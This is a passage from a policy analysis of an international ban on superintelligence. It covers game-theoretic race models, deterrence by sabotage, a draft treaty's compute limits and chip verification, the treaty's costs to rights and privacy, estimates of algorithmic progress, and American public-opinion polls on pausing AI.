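| This state | Its rival | Average payoff | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 20% |
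|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 10 − 100*p* | 5 | −10 |
| Holds back | Races | −10 − 80*p* | −14 | −26 |
| Races | Races | −90*p* | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5%, racing is better whatever the rival does. A state gets 5 points instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −4.5 instead of −14 if its rival races. So both states race and get −4.5 each, although both would get 0 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation Vinge describes.

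At 20%, a state does better by holding back if its rival does, because it would lose 10 points by racing alone. If its rival races, it still does better by racing. This is an assurance game, in which each side will stop if it trusts the other to stop. The game changes at 10%, where the payoff from racing alone falls to zero.

The more dangerous superintelligence looks, the less a state needs to trust its rival for holding back to be the better choice. At a risk of 12.5%, the state must be more than about 78% sure that its rival will also hold back. That threshold falls to about 44% at a risk of 20%, and to about 11% at a risk of 50%.

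In the model so far, a state never gains by holding back against a rival that races, because the danger is the same either way and it might as well try to win. Holding back can become the better choice if competition makes both states less careful. If one builder working alone brings a 20% risk, a state that holds back loses 26 points, while a state that races loses 90 points multiplied by the risk of a two-sided race. Holding back is better once that risk exceeds 26/90, or about 29%. A government that believed the risk was above this level would stop even if it knew its rival would not.

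### When the two sides disagree about the risk

Suppose one government puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would like to stop, but if it knows what its rival believes, it expects a race and joins it, because racing gives it −18 and stopping alone gives it −26. Both therefore race, although the second would have accepted a pact with a government that also put the risk at 20%.

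Both governments would still gain from a treaty that held, since each prefers the treaty's payoff of 0 to what it expects from a race. The worried government needs only reassurance, but the confident one would gain 5 points by cheating. The treaty would therefore have to penalize cheating by more than 5 points, and inspectors who only reported it would not be enough.

The confident government also has a reason to pretend to be worried. If it persuades its rival that it will hold back, the rival may stop, and the confident government would then score 5 points by racing alone instead of −4.5 by racing against an opponent. This is another reason to give little weight to Xi's words about human control.

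The outcome changes again if the worried government thinks a two-sided race would raise the risk from 20% to 30%. Even though its rival races, it would lose 26 points by holding back and 27 by racing. It therefore holds back, so the government that takes the danger less seriously builds the superintelligence.

Persuasion could help more than trust here. If the two governments shared their evidence and both settled on 12.5%, the midpoint of their estimates, the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. Joint research on safety tests could therefore be useful, provided the evidence points to a higher risk. If it pointed to 5%, sharing it would make the worried government want to race as well.

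### More rivals, more hostility and more information

In the game above, a state can only race or stop. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

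A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", its hostility towards its rivals. A team with enmity 0 therefore doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows how capable any team is, a team that gives up a little safety slightly improves its chance of winning but makes its victory more dangerous. These effects balance when safety equals μ divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies their formulas with μ set at 2.

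| Teams and enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and more teams usually do. More information also raises it, which is more surprising. When every team knows where all of them stand, the leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to reduce its precautions that far.

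There are exceptions. Extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. When both μ and enmity are low, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capability rather than only their own.

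The finding about information is a problem for treaty advocates, because inspections might show each side how close the other is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also damage the trust an agreement needs. Their model doesn't show which effect is larger, because the teams in it can't agree to stop. They also assume that no team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory.

### Taxes and second prizes

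The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri treat the race as a contest in which each team's chance of winning depends on how much it invests, how much its rivals invest and how hard the problem is. Each team invests as much as it can without expecting to lose money.

Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams take part in a winner-takes-all race. For example, suppose a team's chance of winning a prize worth 1 is 0.5*x*/(1 + *x* + *y*), where *x* is its own investment and *y* its rival's. If each unit of investment costs 0.1 and the rival stays out, the team can invest 4 units and break even, because its 40% chance of winning is worth the 0.4 it spends. A rival that pays 0.125 a unit would then lose money on average by investing any amount, so it doesn't enter.

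Governments can influence the race by changing the prize. In this example, an 80% tax on the winner would reduce the best investment to zero, so nobody would race. In *How governments can halt the rise of unfriendly, unstoppable super-AI* (World Economic Forum, 2019), Naudé suggests setting the tax according to how unfriendly the AI is, and says that a high enough rate would amount to nationalising it. He also suggests that governments could put safety conditions in their contracts, or offer to buy something just short of superintelligence as a "second prize".

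The second prize could backfire for a government that wants no superintelligence. If it were worth a fifth of the main prize and teams had the same chance of winning it, the leading team in the example would invest 5 units instead of 4, raising its chance of building the superintelligence from 40% to about 42%. Naudé and Dimitri want more investment because they hope it will produce a better and friendlier machine. They considered banning the race but thought a ban was not feasible.

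The tax has a different weakness, since it deters a company only if the company expects to have to pay it, and the government may be unable to collect taxes after a singularity. It also wouldn't deter a state from building superintelligence for its army, because an army doesn't have to earn back what it spends.

Part of this model also fits later events poorly. In 2019 Naudé saw few groups, if any, investing in super-AI, and thought reducing their number was not the most urgent task. Several companies now compete to build it, whereas the simplest version of the model predicts only one competitor. The model can allow for several if they are equally strong or if the leader is trying to make a profit rather than win at any cost.

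### Models in which restraint can win

Newer models give stopping more of a chance. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They argue that the same assumptions make the race too dangerous to run:

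- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the project is finished.
- A machine that can defeat a great power's army could also destroy the state that built it, if that state loses control of it.
- If the state keeps control, the few people in charge of the machine would have enough power at home to end liberal democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. The second point shows that losing control would be terrible, but not that it is likely, and they take no position on the likelihood. In the worked example, a government that puts the risk at 5% will stay in a prisoner's dilemma unless it thinks it would lose more than 190 points in a catastrophe, instead of 90. So their conclusion also depends on the danger of war, or on a higher estimate of the risk.

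Their third point matters most for basic rights. Players in these games hold back because they expect to lose by racing, not because a treaty protects the right to life. But a government that cares about rights might value winning less. If ministers thought a superintelligence under their own control would threaten their citizens' say in government, and counted a win as 5 points instead of 10, they would prefer joint restraint at any risk above about 5.3%. Concern for rights could therefore change the decision when the risk is between about 5.3% and 10%.

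In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to answer the objection that a moratorium goes against a country's interests. They quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a pause by one side would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence with over $53 billion in investment.

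Roussel and colleagues model two states, one ahead of the other, that each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The states' choices depend on the size of the gap between them, how much the winner gains over the loser, how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence, and how much harm a loss of control would do. The analysis yields four possible outcomes.

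| Their name for it | What the states do | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both think a catastrophe would cost far more than they could win |
| Trust | Both pause if each trusts the other, otherwise both race | The cost looks high, but so does the danger of pausing alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader expects to win anyway, and the follower sees a small chance to overtake |
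| Preemption | Both race | The cost looks low, especially when the two are almost level |

A joint pause is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller, and also when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build the technology. The Subversion case is a concern for supporters of a pause by one country, because it suggests that the leader may be able to stop without losing too much, but the country behind it will not necessarily follow.

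The result favours a moratorium partly because the model treats a pause as a handicap on a state's speed, so a state that pauses avoids the whole 15% risk but can still win. This describes slow and careful development better than a ban that ends the project. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, which Roussel and colleagues admit are very uncertain. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

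They mention one complication that supports Vinge. A model by Abraham and colleagues includes the returns a state earns before anyone reaches the goal. If those returns are large, a state may keep going even though it fears the last step, and it is unlikely to know when it has reached the step before last.

### The threat of sabotage

States could also restrain each other without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed deterrence by sabotage. If one state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. They could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. The three men called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured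 destruction, and argued that the great powers are already in this position.

In the worked example, the confident government gains 5 points by racing alone. Suppose its rival has a 50% chance of stopping the project by sabotage. If sabotage only returns everyone to 0, the government still gains 2.5 points on average by racing, so the threat does not deter it. The threat works only if the government loses more than 5 points when its project is destroyed. Wrecking a few data centres might cause a loss that large, but a quiet cyberattack that delays a training run by a month probably would not.

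Critics, including analysts at the American research organisation RAND, doubt that this kind of deterrence would be stable. Unlike a nuclear launch, the training run that will lead to superintelligence can't be recognised, so a nervous government might strike an ordinary commercial project or wait until it was too late. A government that expected sabotage would hide its work and spread it over many sites. If better algorithms matter more than chips, destroying the chips may not gain much time.

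Sabotage could also lead to war. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response after an attack, while sabotage has to happen before a rival has a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman explain that a superintelligence would not give a state a decisive advantage if its rivals could still deter it afterwards. They fear that a government might gamble on a limited strike with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the other side would not escalate. The worried government in the example would gain 26 points by stopping its rival completely, so it might accept a considerable chance of war.

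Successful sabotage would restrict superintelligence, but it would have little to do with basic rights. No parliament would vote on it, no court would review it, and each government would be free to restart its own project as soon as it thought it could do so without consequences.

### What the models cannot tell us about leaders

These models are most useful for identifying which beliefs matter. A leader's choice depends on how likely a catastrophe seems, how bad it would be, how much the winner would gain, and what the other side will probably do. Some common arguments matter less. For instance, showing that China will race is not enough to justify racing, because a government that expected a two-sided race to be dangerous enough would still do better by staying out.

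The models cannot show which of these beliefs leaders hold. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see a loss of control as costly, but their evidence comes largely from scientists' open letters and opinion polls. Presidents may not share those views, and may disagree with their predecessors. The models also treat each state as one person with steady aims, but a leader who expects to leave office in two years may care more about the next election than about a risk ten years away.

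The models also cannot show how likely a ban is, since a modeller can get a race or a pause by choosing different but defensible numbers. A laboratory engineer who puts the risk at 15% and a president who calls it a hoax could accept every payoff in the worked example and still disagree, because the engineer would want a pact with China and the president would want to win the race.

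## Whether a ban could be checked, and what checking would cost in rights

In an assurance game, rival governments need confidence in each other's restraint, and verification could provide it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed plan for verification in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with 15 articles and a long commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, so they start from the view that a ban's benefits outweigh its harms.

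### What the draft treaty forbids

The treaty forbids members from building a superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the treaty's working rules limit training compute.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
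| Over 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the American bill and less than a hundredth of the computation used in the largest training runs, which have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were above the limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The treaty's technical body could exempt projects it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical AI.

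Developers could still make AI more capable with better methods, so the treaty also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, make it possible to train AI outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. Countries could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body prohibits. Research on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal if it did not advance AI in general.

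### Finding and watching the chips

The treaty measures computing power in H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. Anyone with more than 16 of them, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to house them in a declared building that inspectors can enter, but would still own them and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

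Officials would start with the largest clusters:

1. On the first day, they begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips.
2. By day 10, they reach those with more than 1,000.
3. By day 100, they reach those with more than 100.
4. Over two years, they find the rest, down to 16.

They would use owners' reports, sales records, electricity data, satellite images and informants. The last step doesn't fit the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to find and declare everything. Many members would probably be in breach by the fifth month without trying to cheat.

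Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Once the chips are in a declared building, inspectors would check, in person and by camera, that nobody uses them for forbidden training. If the inspectors could not be sure of this, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

### Who inspects and what follows a breach

An Executive Council would run the treaty. It would have two members at first, the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Any country could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, but would not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

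The weak point is that every member of the Council must agree to a surprise inspection. The United States and China could each block one on its own territory, so the formal guarantee is weakest between the two countries that most need it. A refusal would still look suspicious, and both countries would keep using their spies and satellites.

A government accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council could then order extra monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project or bomb its hardware, even in a country that never joined the treaty. The attacker would have to give its reasons publicly and stop once the danger was over. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

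For most countries, these penalties would easily outweigh the gain from cheating. The threat is less credible against the Council's own members, because China is unlikely to bomb a data centre in Texas while the United States has nuclear weapons.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch six stages. In the first, the United States and China would make a joint declaration and share some information. In the second, they would set up secure channels, exchange yearly confidential reports and give notice of large training runs. The incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 would belong to this stage. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full treaty would come fourth, safety research fifth and, if that research succeeds, the careful development of superintelligence sixth. The ban would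 therefore be temporary, though it could last for decades.

The treaty's drafters concede that it would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt companies and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist and that a secret state project might defeat it. They still prefer it to an AI race, which they consider more dangerous.

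### How a fixed limit wears out

The main technical weakness of a limit on training compute is that researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ operations today, so a law sets its limit there. If efficiency triples every year, the same ability will take 10²⁵ ÷ 3³ operations after three years. The table also shows how long the training would take on 16 H100s, the most the treaty lets anyone own without monitoring.

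| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 20 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | 9 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²² | 34 days |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2 days |

These times are rough because they are based on the drafters' estimate that 16 H100s perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days, and they leave out the memory a large model needs. But with even the slowest improvement, a patient group could finish a previously impractical project within a year.

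The rate of three times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months. Their 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to an improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a halving time of about 9 months for image recognition.

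The estimate of six times a year comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper put 179 models on one scale of ability, then used three families of Llama models to estimate how much ability increases with extra compute. The results differed so much between families that the plausible range runs from no improvement to 50 times a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest rate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the training that developers do after the first, largest run. The median across ability levels was 16 times a year, and a weighted average gave 60. Its forecast is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Developers increasingly train models to do well on tests, which probably makes these figures too high.

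The estimates also measure different things. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.5 over the period it studied. The compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Reproducing an existing ability with less compute is evidently much easier than extending the best models. A limit meant to stop people from reproducing a known danger therefore loses its effect sooner than one meant to stop them from building something new.

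A steady yearly rate of progress is also a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. A treaty could look secure for several years and then lose most of its margin when a single new design is published.

### Why the treaty restricts research

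The drafters propose starting with a low limit, testing new models regularly and lowering the limit when necessary. They admit that this can't work for long by itself, because the number of chips a person may own without monitoring would have to fall too. If efficiency tripled every year, a threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to 0.6 of an H100 after three years.

This is why they want to restrict research. The rates in the table are for a world where thousands of people are paid to make AI more efficient. If the restrictions slowed efficiency gains to 1.2 times a year (an invented figure), the same ability would still take about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations after three years, and the limit would need only a small adjustment.

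Research, however, is harder to monitor than chips, because a new method may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, adds in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a state may refuse to let foreign inspectors see its classified research even if it has nothing to hide. He classes lost control over chips as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because a method stays known once it is published.

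AI that does research is a further problem. In August 2025 the drafters thought that existing models were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so their treaty lets companies keep running them. That assumption looks much weaker after METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. If today's models can do restricted research, inspectors would have to check how people use models as well as how they train them. Barnett thinks checking use would be much harder, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few.

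### What inspectors can check today

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. They divide verification into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI gets cheaper to train. The table combines their findings with those of the treaty's drafters.

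| Task | Possible today? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Find very large data centres | Yes | Access to military sites |
| Track new chips | Yes, because few companies can make them | Cooperation of the producing countries |
| Confirm how declared chips are used | Yes, with inspectors on site or the power off | Secure hardware for remote checks |
| Find small hidden clusters | Not reliably | No dependable method |
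| Confirm that nobody does banned research | Only partly | Small groups and secret state programmes |

New hardware would mostly make inspections cheaper and less intrusive. A secure chip could report that it was running an approved model without revealing anything else. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found plausible methods for every part of verification, with up to six independent layers of checks so that one failure need not ruin the whole system. But they doubt that chips are secure enough yet. Inspectors have to be on site until hardware can resist a hostile government, and the treaty's drafters cite an estimate that such hardware would take two to five years to develop.

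Existing chips are the biggest uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with spies and legal powers would do better. Satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, but that is over 600 times the treaty's limit.

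The danger from a secret project would depend on its size. Nobody knows how many operations superintelligence would take, but suppose it took 10²⁷, about ten times as many as the largest training runs reported in the *International AI Safety Report*. A project with 1,000 H100 chips would need about 32 years, so other countries could tolerate it while they looked for it. A project with 100,000 would need about four months. It would use only about 0.5% of the world's leading AI chips, so inspectors who had found 99% of the world's supply could still miss a dangerous project.

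If efficiency also improved sixfold each year for three years, the project with 1,000 chips would finish in under two months. A treaty can therefore still work despite small violations of its chip rules, as long as its research rules are followed.

### Surveillance and the freedom to publish

A ban on these terms would at first hardly affect most people's privacy. They could keep their computers and today's chatbots. The treaty mainly puts large chip owners and AI researchers under surveillance. Before a medium-sized training run, inspectors could examine all the training data, which might include medical or bank records. The treaty forbids inspectors to take the data away and requires a log of who saw it.

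American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, track their careers and place auditors in some organisations. The loss of privacy would depend on how many people this covers. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that some 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and that millions know the basics. Tracking only the companies' technical staff would resemble the monitoring of nuclear scientists, while tracking everyone who knows the basics would be mass surveillance.

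A long ban would probably have to sacrifice some privacy or some freedom of research. If AI research continues freely, the compute limit will eventually cover home computers, and the drafters say that monitoring those would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. To leave home computers alone, governments would have to restrict what scientists may study and publish.

The limits on publication would face legal challenges in the United States. American law already treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that wanted to explain the hydrogen bomb. Secrecy would be harder to defend for AI research, since much of it is already public and the same methods improve harmless products.

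### Punishment without a clear appeal

The treaty lets each country set its own criminal penalties, which should be proportionate but strong enough to deter. Its commentary says the penalties may need to be severe and suggests that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

What counts as a crime could also change quickly. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body could change the definition of restricted research immediately, for up to 30 days, before the Council approved the change. A doctoral student's legal project could become illegal within days. This conflicts with the proportionality test, which requires people to be able to know the law. Countries could fix the problem by punishing only those who continue after a warning.

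The treaty also presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. This is reasonable between governments, because inspectors can't know what a laboratory intends. But if a parliament copied the presumption into criminal law, a start-up that miscounted its computing operations could face a punishment designed for people who risk everyone's lives. That would be hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

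Researchers could ask the technical body to clarify or change a definition, but the treaty gives them no court where they can challenge its answer. Only governments can raise a formal dispute. Researchers' right to an effective remedy would therefore depend on national judges, who may have no power over an international body. The treaty protects whistleblowers better. It forbids members to punish people who report violations, voids contracts that would silence them, and promises asylum to them and their families. In some countries that would be more protection than they have now.

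### Power in the hands of two governments

The two founding members of the Council could amend the treaty for everyone, because a change takes effect once the Council agrees. A Brazilian or a Kenyan would be safer from a foreign superintelligence, but would live under rules their own government could not vote on. This repeats the problem of domination, with two governments in place of an AI company. Adding countries to the Council would help, but every new member would also have a veto.

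The power to use force is the most serious threat to rights. A strike on a data centre could kill its staff, and the treaty's instruction to limit harm to civilians applies only "wherever practical". The treaty justifies early strikes as self-defence under the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A government that wanted to weaken a rival could also exaggerate the danger. The Council would review each strike only afterwards, and an attacker on the Council could block a finding against itself.

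### Whether the record of weapons controls is reassuring

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that arms treaties did not bring totalitarianism. They also argue, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that governments already regulate so much that one more ban would add little to their power. The treaty's drafters add that American nuclear plants have resident government inspectors and that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. Few people in those countries would say that this monitoring has taken away their freedom.

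Inspectors can monitor large clusters of AI chips much as they monitor enriched uranium, because both are expensive, depend on rare equipment and have few owners. They can do this without entering anyone's home. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this holds only if the ban comes before people can do serious AI development on a laptop.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works much less well for research, because nuclear weapons science was secret almost from the start, while AI methods are spread across universities and companies worldwide. Cryptography may be a better comparison. Until 1996 the United States treated it as a weapon under export rules, which held back the private use of software that protects people's messages. This limited ordinary people's privacy in the name of security, though it did not produce a tyranny.

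Weapons controls have also harmed people without creating tyranny at home. Iraq and Iran suffered sanctions and air strikes over their weapons programmes, and most of the people affected had no say in those programmes. An AI treaty could do similar harm to people in countries that refused to join. It would also give governments that already repress their scientists a respectable reason to question them and inspect their work.

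The drafters' strongest answer is their prediction that, without a treaty, a private company will build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. If they are right, inspectors with limited powers are a much smaller threat to self-government. But a government could also choose licensing, so it should compare a ban with licensing as well as with an unregulated race.

Licensing would reduce these burdens on rights less than it might seem. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same monitoring as stopping it, because officials still have to know where the chips are and what they do. Rules based on company reports or lawsuits would need much less monitoring but would also give less protection. Compared with licensing, a ban would mainly add the loss of useful AI and much stricter limits on research.

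Safeguards could reduce the danger of abuse. Governments could add an independent court, publish the inspectors' findings and forbid the use of inspection data for other purposes. They could also set an expiry date, which the draft lacks. It provides only for a review every three years and leaves open the exact conditions for lifting the ban. If the ban lapsed unless both governments renewed it, officials would have to keep justifying their powers. But each government would also know when the other might start racing again, and could prepare for it.

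## Public opinion, insiders' warnings and forecasts

A ban on superintelligence might have to last for decades, so it would need voters' support through many elections. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but how many want a ban depends heavily on how the pollsters ask.

### Bans, pauses and safety standards

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), says that 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted companies to build it as quickly as possible.

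The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). But his 95% includes the roughly 31% who gave neither of these answers.

The 64% also includes people with different views. When the institute broke down opinion on "expert-level" AI, 40% wanted a halt until it was safe and 17% never wanted it. If opinion on superhuman AI divides similarly, most of the 64% want a halt until it is safe, not a permanent ban.

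In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar plan to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. It found that 68% supported the plan and 25% opposed it, and that 63% of Republicans supported it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Voters had to accept or reject the pause and the ban together, so the result doesn't show how many people want only one of them.

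Support for a ban falls sharply when people can choose safety standards instead. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 poll in which 1,007 likely voters had to choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice | Preferred | Less popular |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% |
| Safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% |
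| A temporary ban or no rules | Ban, 63% | No rules, 17% |

A politician could therefore say truthfully that voters prefer a ban, or that they reject one, depending on which alternative the ban is compared with. The ban in this poll covered all more powerful systems, though, and one limited to superintelligence might get more support.

Support also looks weaker when a question includes the case for continuing development. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults whether AI was already advanced enough and needed a pause, or whether companies should keep building stronger models for their benefits. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults polled the same week wanted to stop AI completely.

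These questions are about safety and speed rather than human rights, but some of people's fears are close to concerns about rights. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll in which 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. Many more saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs (65%) or leave people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%). Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans share the fear about decisions, which resembles the argument from self-government. A politician who wanted to ban superintelligence might therefore persuade more people by talking about control over their own lives than about extinction. But the poll was about AI in general, and people can worry about depending on chatbots without having an opinion on superintelligence.

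### Questions that mention China

Many voters want AI developed cautiously even when a pollster mentions competition with China, which opponents of a ban say would take the lead. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose careful development, though the question did not offer a ban as an option.

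In 2023 the AI Policy Institute and YouGov asked 1,118 Americans five questions based on the idea that it is better for America to have superintelligence than for China to. A majority rejected the idea each time, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. In the same poll, 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, almost the same share as in the Future of Life Institute's survey two years later.

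Other results are less encouraging for supporters of a ban. CBS News reports that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though they also want AI development to slow down. In the Politico poll, 2024 Trump voters favoured a pause by only 44% to 40%, and almost half of them said the country should not fall behind others in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

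In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, Americans rated the importance of each government goal for AI separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

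The United States can slow down and still advance faster than China only if China slows down too. People who want both should therefore favour a treaty, but none of these questions was about one.

### Opinion in other countries

Public First also put its question about a pause to more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Across the six countries, between 45% and 51% wanted a pause and between 31% and 40% wanted to continue, according to the Ukrainian outlet IRTAFax. YouGov asked British adults only about a ban in a January 2025 poll for ControlAI, and 60% said they would outlaw AI smarter than humans.

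None of these surveys covers China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. This is weak evidence of Chinese views on superintelligence, because the question was about everyday products, and because online surveys in China mostly reach educated people in cities. Even if most Chinese people wanted a ban, they could not vote for a party that promised one.

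### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on dozens of local measures about data centres. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives an early count from *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker run by the polling firm Redbud Consulting. Of 45 measures, 33 restrictions had passed, six more measures were heading the same way, and five places had posted no results. The tracker's later total was 44 results for restriction, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The only exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota.

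Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 41 measures and found the same exception. According to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), voters passed 27 of the other 40, all of which limited or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They defeated the remaining 13, which favoured data centres and seven of which were non-binding.

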